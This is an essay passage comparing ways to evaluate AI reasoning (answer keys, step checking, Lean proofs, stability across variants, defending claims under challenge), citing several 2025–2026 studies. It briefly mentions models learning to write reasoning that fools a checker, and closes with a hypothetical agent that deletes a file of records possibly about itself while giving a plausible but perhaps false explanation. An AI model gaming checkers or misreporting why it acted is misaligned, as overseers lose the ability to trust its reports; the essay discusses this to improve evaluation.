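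In one puzzle, the top and bottom objects disappear, and a person's rule was to remove those two. Gemini 2.5 Pro received the grids with a number for each colour. Its rule was to sort the shapes by size, then by colour number, and remove the first two. This fitted all the examples but gave the wrong answer for the new grid. In another puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4's rule chose the second smallest of the numbers that occurred least often, which happened to give the right colour.

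| | Correct grids (%) | Share of correct grids with an unintended or wrong rule (%) |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6 | about 27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4 | about 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0 | about 19 |
| People | 73.0 | about 7 |

OpenAI's o3 was slightly more accurate than people but used the intended idea less often, so its accuracy is a less certain guide to how it would do on puzzles where a shortcut fails. The comparison probably favours people, because they saw pictures in which colours had no numbers. The researchers also could not classify about 19 per cent of the rules people gave with correct answers. A model's stated rule may not be the one it used, although the rule and the grid agreed in more than 90 per cent of the cases they examined.

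When the models received pictures instead of numbers, the scores erred in the opposite direction, understating how often the models found the intended rule. o3 produced only 29.2 per cent of the grids correctly but gave the intended rule for 40 per cent.

Newer models, which Beger and colleagues did not test, still have trouble reading pictures. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested models on interactive puzzles like those websites use to keep out bots. GPT-6 Astra failed 97 of 375 attempts and Gemini 4 Argon failed 153. Across all the models tested, 57.1 per cent of failures came from misreading the picture, most often its depth, and 35.5 per cent from faulty reasoning. Most of the failures were therefore not evidence of poor reasoning.

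Answer keys are sometimes wrong, so a model could reason well and still lose a mark. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used test, and found that 16 of the official answers were incorrect or physically impossible.

Correct answers are a good standard when people can establish them independently and the test resembles the work the model will do. Someone choosing a model to read thousands of invoices can check its answers on a few hundred and learn most of what she needs to know. She learns much less about how the model will perform when the invoices change.

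### Checked steps

Checking the steps catches errors that cancel out, like the two slips in 17 × 24 that still gave 408, but it requires a reliable reader. Markers at the International Mathematical Olympiad, who give each proof up to seven points, must judge how much a gap matters and whether an odd-looking step is wrong.

People often disagree when they judge the same work. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) reports that Daniel Starch and Edward Elliott gave identical exam papers to many teachers in 1912 and 1913 and got marks that differed by dozens of points. In a more recent study of programming courses, 28 graders who shared a marking guide hardly agreed with one another, and they were inconsistent when they marked the same work twice.

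Yeadon and colleagues measured how often readers agree about the steps in a model's solution. They had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each write numbered solutions to 79 of the physics questions. Physicists looked for the first false step in most of the 237 solutions. Separately, two AI models debated every solution and gave a verdict. The table shows how often six people agreed with each other in a small pilot, and how often the physicists agreed with the AI verdicts.

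| | Six people in the pilot (%) | Physicists and AI (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Is the final answer right? | 93.0 | 95.6 |
| Is there a false step? | 85.9 | 79.3 |
| Which false step comes first? | 43.4 | 51.4 |

After the lead researcher had settled the disagreements, 154 solutions had the right answer, but 24 of these (about 16 per cent) contained a false step. The models therefore scored 65 per cent on answers alone and 55 per cent if a solution also had to be free of false steps. The gap is uncertain because the lead researcher had to decide the label himself for 16 of those 24 solutions. It could also be larger under a stricter standard, because Yeadon and colleagues counted false claims but not missing arguments, so a true statement that did not follow from the earlier lines would have passed.

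The gap can be much wider in other settings. In a 2025 maze experiment by Valmeekam and colleagues, one small model produced an invalid trace before more than half of its correct paths.

#### Models that check other models

Having people score steps is slow and expensive, so developers also train models to do it. Such a model might give the three steps of a solution probabilities of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.60 of being correct. Multiplying these gives 0.56, which a developer can use to choose between solutions or as a reward in training. Yeadon and colleagues cite evidence that labels for individual steps train models better than labels for final answers. They also cite the risk that a model trained to satisfy a checker will learn to write reasoning that gets past it.

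Their own experiment showed how easily the answer can influence a checker. They gave the solutions to eight models and asked whether each solution contained an error. They scored the checkers by averaging the share of faulty solutions they caught and the share of sound ones they passed, so guessing would score 0.5. The checkers averaged 0.637 without the official answer and 0.796 with it.

When given the correct answer, the checkers caught 29.9 percentage points more of the solutions with wrong answers, where they could see that the conclusion did not match. They caught 8.3 percentage points fewer of the solutions that reached the right answer through a false step, although this drop could be due to chance.

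Yeadon and colleagues then gave seven of the checkers solutions with wrong answers and told them that the answers were correct. The share marked as faulty fell by 65.9 percentage points, although the solutions had not changed. When the researchers instead presented a wrong answer as the official one, the share of sound solutions marked as faulty rose by 58 percentage points. In 82.9 per cent of the sound solutions newly marked as faulty, the checkers placed the supposed error at a step in the middle of the working. They were rejecting sound steps because the final answer differed from the official one, much as Evans's students accepted or rejected arguments according to whether they believed the conclusion.

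#### Proofs that a computer checks

Lean, the programming language used to check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, avoids this problem. A small program at its centre checks every step against fixed logical rules, regardless of how plausible the conclusion looks. For example, suppose someone wants to prove that the sum of two even numbers, 2*k* and 2*m*, is even. Lean requires a number whose double is the sum, namely *k* + *m*, and a proof that 2*k* + 2*m* = 2(*k* + *m*). It will not accept "so the sum is clearly even" instead. Human mathematicians leave out thousands of steps like this, which is partly why translating their proofs into Lean takes so long.

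On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof about multiplying square matrices, which are tables of numbers. Andreas Maier described it that month in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. The method taught at school takes about *n*³ operations for two *n*-by-*n* tables. Decades of research had lowered the exponent to about 2.37, and many researchers expected it to reach 2. OpenAI proved that the exponent is exactly 9/4 for very large tables. Doubling *n* therefore multiplies the work by about 4.8 (2^2.25), compared with 8 for the school method.

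OpenAI published the faster method in October, and outside researchers have since proved it again. The November paper added a proof that no method can do better, with the exponent formalised in Lean. Lean's check would give the same result whether the model had guessed the main idea, retrieved it from an obscure paper or worked it out line by line, and that result is enough for someone who wants to know how fast computers can multiply matrices.

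A checked proof can still mislead if the theorem's formal statement doesn't mean what people think it means. In Lean, subtracting one natural number from another never gives less than zero, so Lean accepts a proof that 3 − 5 = 0. A careless statement of a famous problem could contain a similar quirk that makes it easy to prove. A proof can also rest on an extra assumption that someone added without proving it. For these reasons, people checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis examined the theorem's statement as well as running the code.

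Lean suits mathematics and software, where people can state exactly what they want to prove. In most other subjects, a person or a model has to judge the steps. This is still worth doing because the judge can spot a wrong fact or a bad calculation, but the judge should not know the expected answer while checking.

### Stability

One correct answer is weak evidence that the next will be correct too. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 544 questions that most people find easy. One shows coffee mugs and asks how many of the front ones have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and models get several tries at each.

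Two measures help to separate what a model can do from what it does reliably. If a model has a probability *pᵢ* of answering question *i* correctly on any one try, then

chance of at least one success in *k* tries = average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ

chance of success on all *k* tries = average of pᵢᵏ.

Suppose one model always answers the same 97 out of 100 questions correctly and always gets the other three wrong, while a second model has a 97 per cent chance of answering each question correctly. Both score 97 per cent on average on a single try. If each question is asked four times, the first model gets 97 per cent of the questions right all four times, but the second gets only about 88.5 per cent right all four times (0.97⁴). The second model will almost certainly answer every question correctly at least once, so it has an ability that the first lacks but doesn't use it dependably.

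The best five of the 18 models that Kelly and colleagues tested were more like the second model. They answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try and scored 100 per cent on the measure that allowed repeated tries. They averaged 85.8 per cent, ranging from 80.5 to 92.4, when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. Across all 18 models, the gap between the repeated-tries score and the consistency score ran from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Misread images accounted for 73 per cent of wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with images than with text.

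These figures don't show how often models fail at easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong in the first half of 2026. They also preferred failures that would look absurd. But the gap between results on one try and on many doesn't depend on the questions being typical, and it matters to anyone who plans to leave a model working unsupervised.

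In *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026), Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues applied a stricter test to the kind of grid puzzle used at Santa Fe. They generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each, where earlier versions had about three. Anyone can download the models they tested. The best model completed 63 per cent of the grids, but it completed all ten grids for fewer than 24 per cent of the puzzles.

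If a model either found the right rule and applied it perfectly or missed it altogether, those two figures would be about equal. If it had an independent 63 per cent chance of getting each grid right, it would complete all ten in only about one puzzle in a hundred. The real result lies in between, so the models had probably found part of the rule in many puzzles but applied it unevenly, or had found a rule that worked for only some of the grids. Mondorf and colleagues also found that the networks' internal representations of puzzles tended to group together when the puzzles called for the same operation, such as moving or recolouring an object. A model that gives unstable answers may therefore still have formed some general ideas.

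A reliable shortcut can also pass a test of stability. Mitchell mentioned Clever Hans to Quanta Magazine, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that answered sums by tapping its hoof. Hans repeatedly got new sums right. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then had people question the horse from out of sight, or ask questions they couldn't answer themselves, and Hans failed. The horse had been reading tiny changes in people's faces as it reached the right number.

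Asking Hans a thousand more sums would not have revealed this, because he could see the questioner's face each time. A stability test depends on which variants the testers choose, so they need some idea of what the shortcut might be. Mitchell describes an AI system that did well on questions about diagrams in scientific papers. It also did well without the diagrams, because the wording of the questions gave away the answers.

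Stability suits tasks that a model will repeat many times and where some details clearly should not matter. It is less useful when several answers are equally good, since a model can give different but sound proofs of the same theorem.

### Defence under challenge

A teacher who suspects a pupil of copying an essay may ask her to explain it. The philosopher Robert Brandom puts this kind of questioning at the centre of his account of reasons. Muhammad explains in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose* that, on this account, a person who makes a claim takes on a *commitment*, which gives others the right to work out what follows from it and to object. She is *entitled* to the claim if she can defend it, but if she accepts something that rules it out, she loses that entitlement and has to repair or withdraw the claim.

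An engineer who says that a bridge is safe for lorries is also committed to the claim that it can carry 30 tonnes, whether or not she has thought about it. If a colleague shows her a cracked beam, she can argue that the crack is harmless, restrict her claim to light traffic, or withdraw it. She can't accept that the beam will break and still say that lorries may cross.

What follows from a claim depends on what else the speaker accepts. In Brandom's example, a berry's red colour is a reason to think it ripe if it is a raspberry, but unripe if it is a blackberry. People therefore keep track of one another's commitments during a conversation, which Brandom compares to keeping score in a game.

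In November 2025 Muhammad tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet against this standard. He asked whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. The model answered that adults should be free to choose their relationships, that AI companions can give lonely people "genuine comfort", and that regulation was better than a ban. Muhammad then challenged the model twice.

Muhammad first restated the issue in harsher terms, such as "manipulative targeting", and asked the model to reconsider. It agreed that these were serious concerns but still favoured regulation, comparing AI companions to social media and dating apps. Muhammad objects that if companies do exploit lonely people, the appeal to free choice no longer works as it did, and the model never explained why regulation would still be enough.

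Muhammad next told the model to suppose that long-term studies had found that AI companions make people more withdrawn and harm their mental health. The model agreed that this would contradict the benefits it had described and make a ban easier to defend. But its answer stayed conditional, and it never stated that its earlier claim about comfort was false. Muhammad concludes that the model could describe how a reasonable speaker would change her mind but did not clearly revise its own position.

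This is a good way to question a model, but the verdict is too harsh. The studies were imaginary, so "if" was the right word. Evidence of harm also doesn't show that a government should ban something, since people can accept that alcohol is harmful and still want it to be legal. A person who answered as Claude did might simply have been careful. Muhammad also recognises that one short conversation with one model is very little evidence.

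Muhammad's reply to the objection that people do no better is more persuasive. He grants that people often dodge a challenge or forget what they said, but others can bring it up later and hold them to it. A chatbot may not be bound by what it conceded once the conversation ends, and it may repeat the original claim to the next user. Developers could partly change this by giving a model a lasting record of its commitments, but someone would still have to answer for them, and at present that is the developer or the user. Muhammad therefore recommends treating a model's explanations as help with a decision for which people remain responsible.

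A model can argue fluently for a false claim, or withdraw a true one just because somebody objects. To guard against both, a tester can raise unsound objections as well as sound ones. A model that gives way to 90 per cent of the sound objections and 80 per cent of the unsound ones is mostly responding to being contradicted. The difference of 10 points is a better measure of how well it tells the two apart than the 90 per cent alone, which would make it seem open to reason.

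The result also depends on who is judging. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* reports that in British clinical examinations for doctors, about one result in 25 changed between pass and fail depending on how strict or lenient the examiner was. Questioning is most useful when nobody has an answer key and a person who knows the subject can ask about the weak points. It can also show what a recommendation depends on, which may not be clear from a single polished answer.

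### The four standards on three tasks

| | A proof | A medical recommendation | An AI agent's explanation of its action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Useful only if the problem has an answer to check | Informative over many patients, weak for one | May show that the action worked, but not why the agent took it |
| Checked steps | Decisive, if the theorem says what people intended | Can catch false facts and wrong doses | Can show that the reasons are good, but not that they were the agent's |
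| Stability | Adds little once a proof is certified | Shows whether irrelevant details change the advice | Useful if testers also remove the stated reason |
| Defence | Helps people understand the proof | Brings out facts that would change the advice | Weak, because a false explanation can be easy to defend |

For a proof, checking the steps is clearly the best standard. One certified proof establishes the theorem, even if the model failed to find it in a hundred other attempts. Questioning the model still has some value, because good answers could help mathematicians such as Alpöge understand the parts of a proof they did not work out themselves.

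A medical recommendation has to be checked in several ways. Suppose a model advises a blood thinner for a woman with an irregular heartbeat, to reduce her risk of a stroke. If she never has a stroke, that doesn't show the advice was right, because she might not have had one anyway. The model's record with thousands of similar patients would be much better evidence. A doctor can check the model's facts and arithmetic, but no program can certify that the benefit to this woman outweighs the danger of bleeding.

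Testers can also present her case with the symptoms in a different order and see whether the advice stays the same. They should then change something that matters, such as how well her kidneys work, and see whether the model adjusts the drug or the dose, because a model that recommended the same pill to everyone would pass the first test. During the consultation, the doctor can ask what would make the model change its advice. If it mentions recent bleeding, and the woman had a stomach ulcer last month, that answer is useful to the doctor whether or not the reasons the model first gave were its real ones.

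The agent's explanation is the hardest to judge, because it is a claim about what caused the action. Suppose an agent that looks after a company's computers deletes a file of old records and reports that the disk was nearly full. The report may be true, deleting old records may have been a sensible remedy, and the agent could defend the decision at length. None of this shows that the agent deleted the file because the disk was nearly full, just as Lehrer's lawyer could give a sound argument for a belief that rested on tarot cards.

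Chacón Sartori borrows the philosopher Peter Lipton's distinction between "lovely" explanations, which are simple and satisfying, and "likely" ones, which are probably true. People tend to be drawn to lovely explanations, and he suggests that training models to write text people find convincing favours them too. He counts an explanation as grounded only if its causal claims predict what happens when someone intervenes.

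The company can do this by running copies of the agent in the same situation but with plenty of free disk space. If these copies leave the file alone, and others delete it when the disk is full, that is good evidence for the explanation. If copies delete the file either way, the full disk probably wasn't needed for the deletion, and the company should look for another cause. It could start with what the file recorded about the agent.
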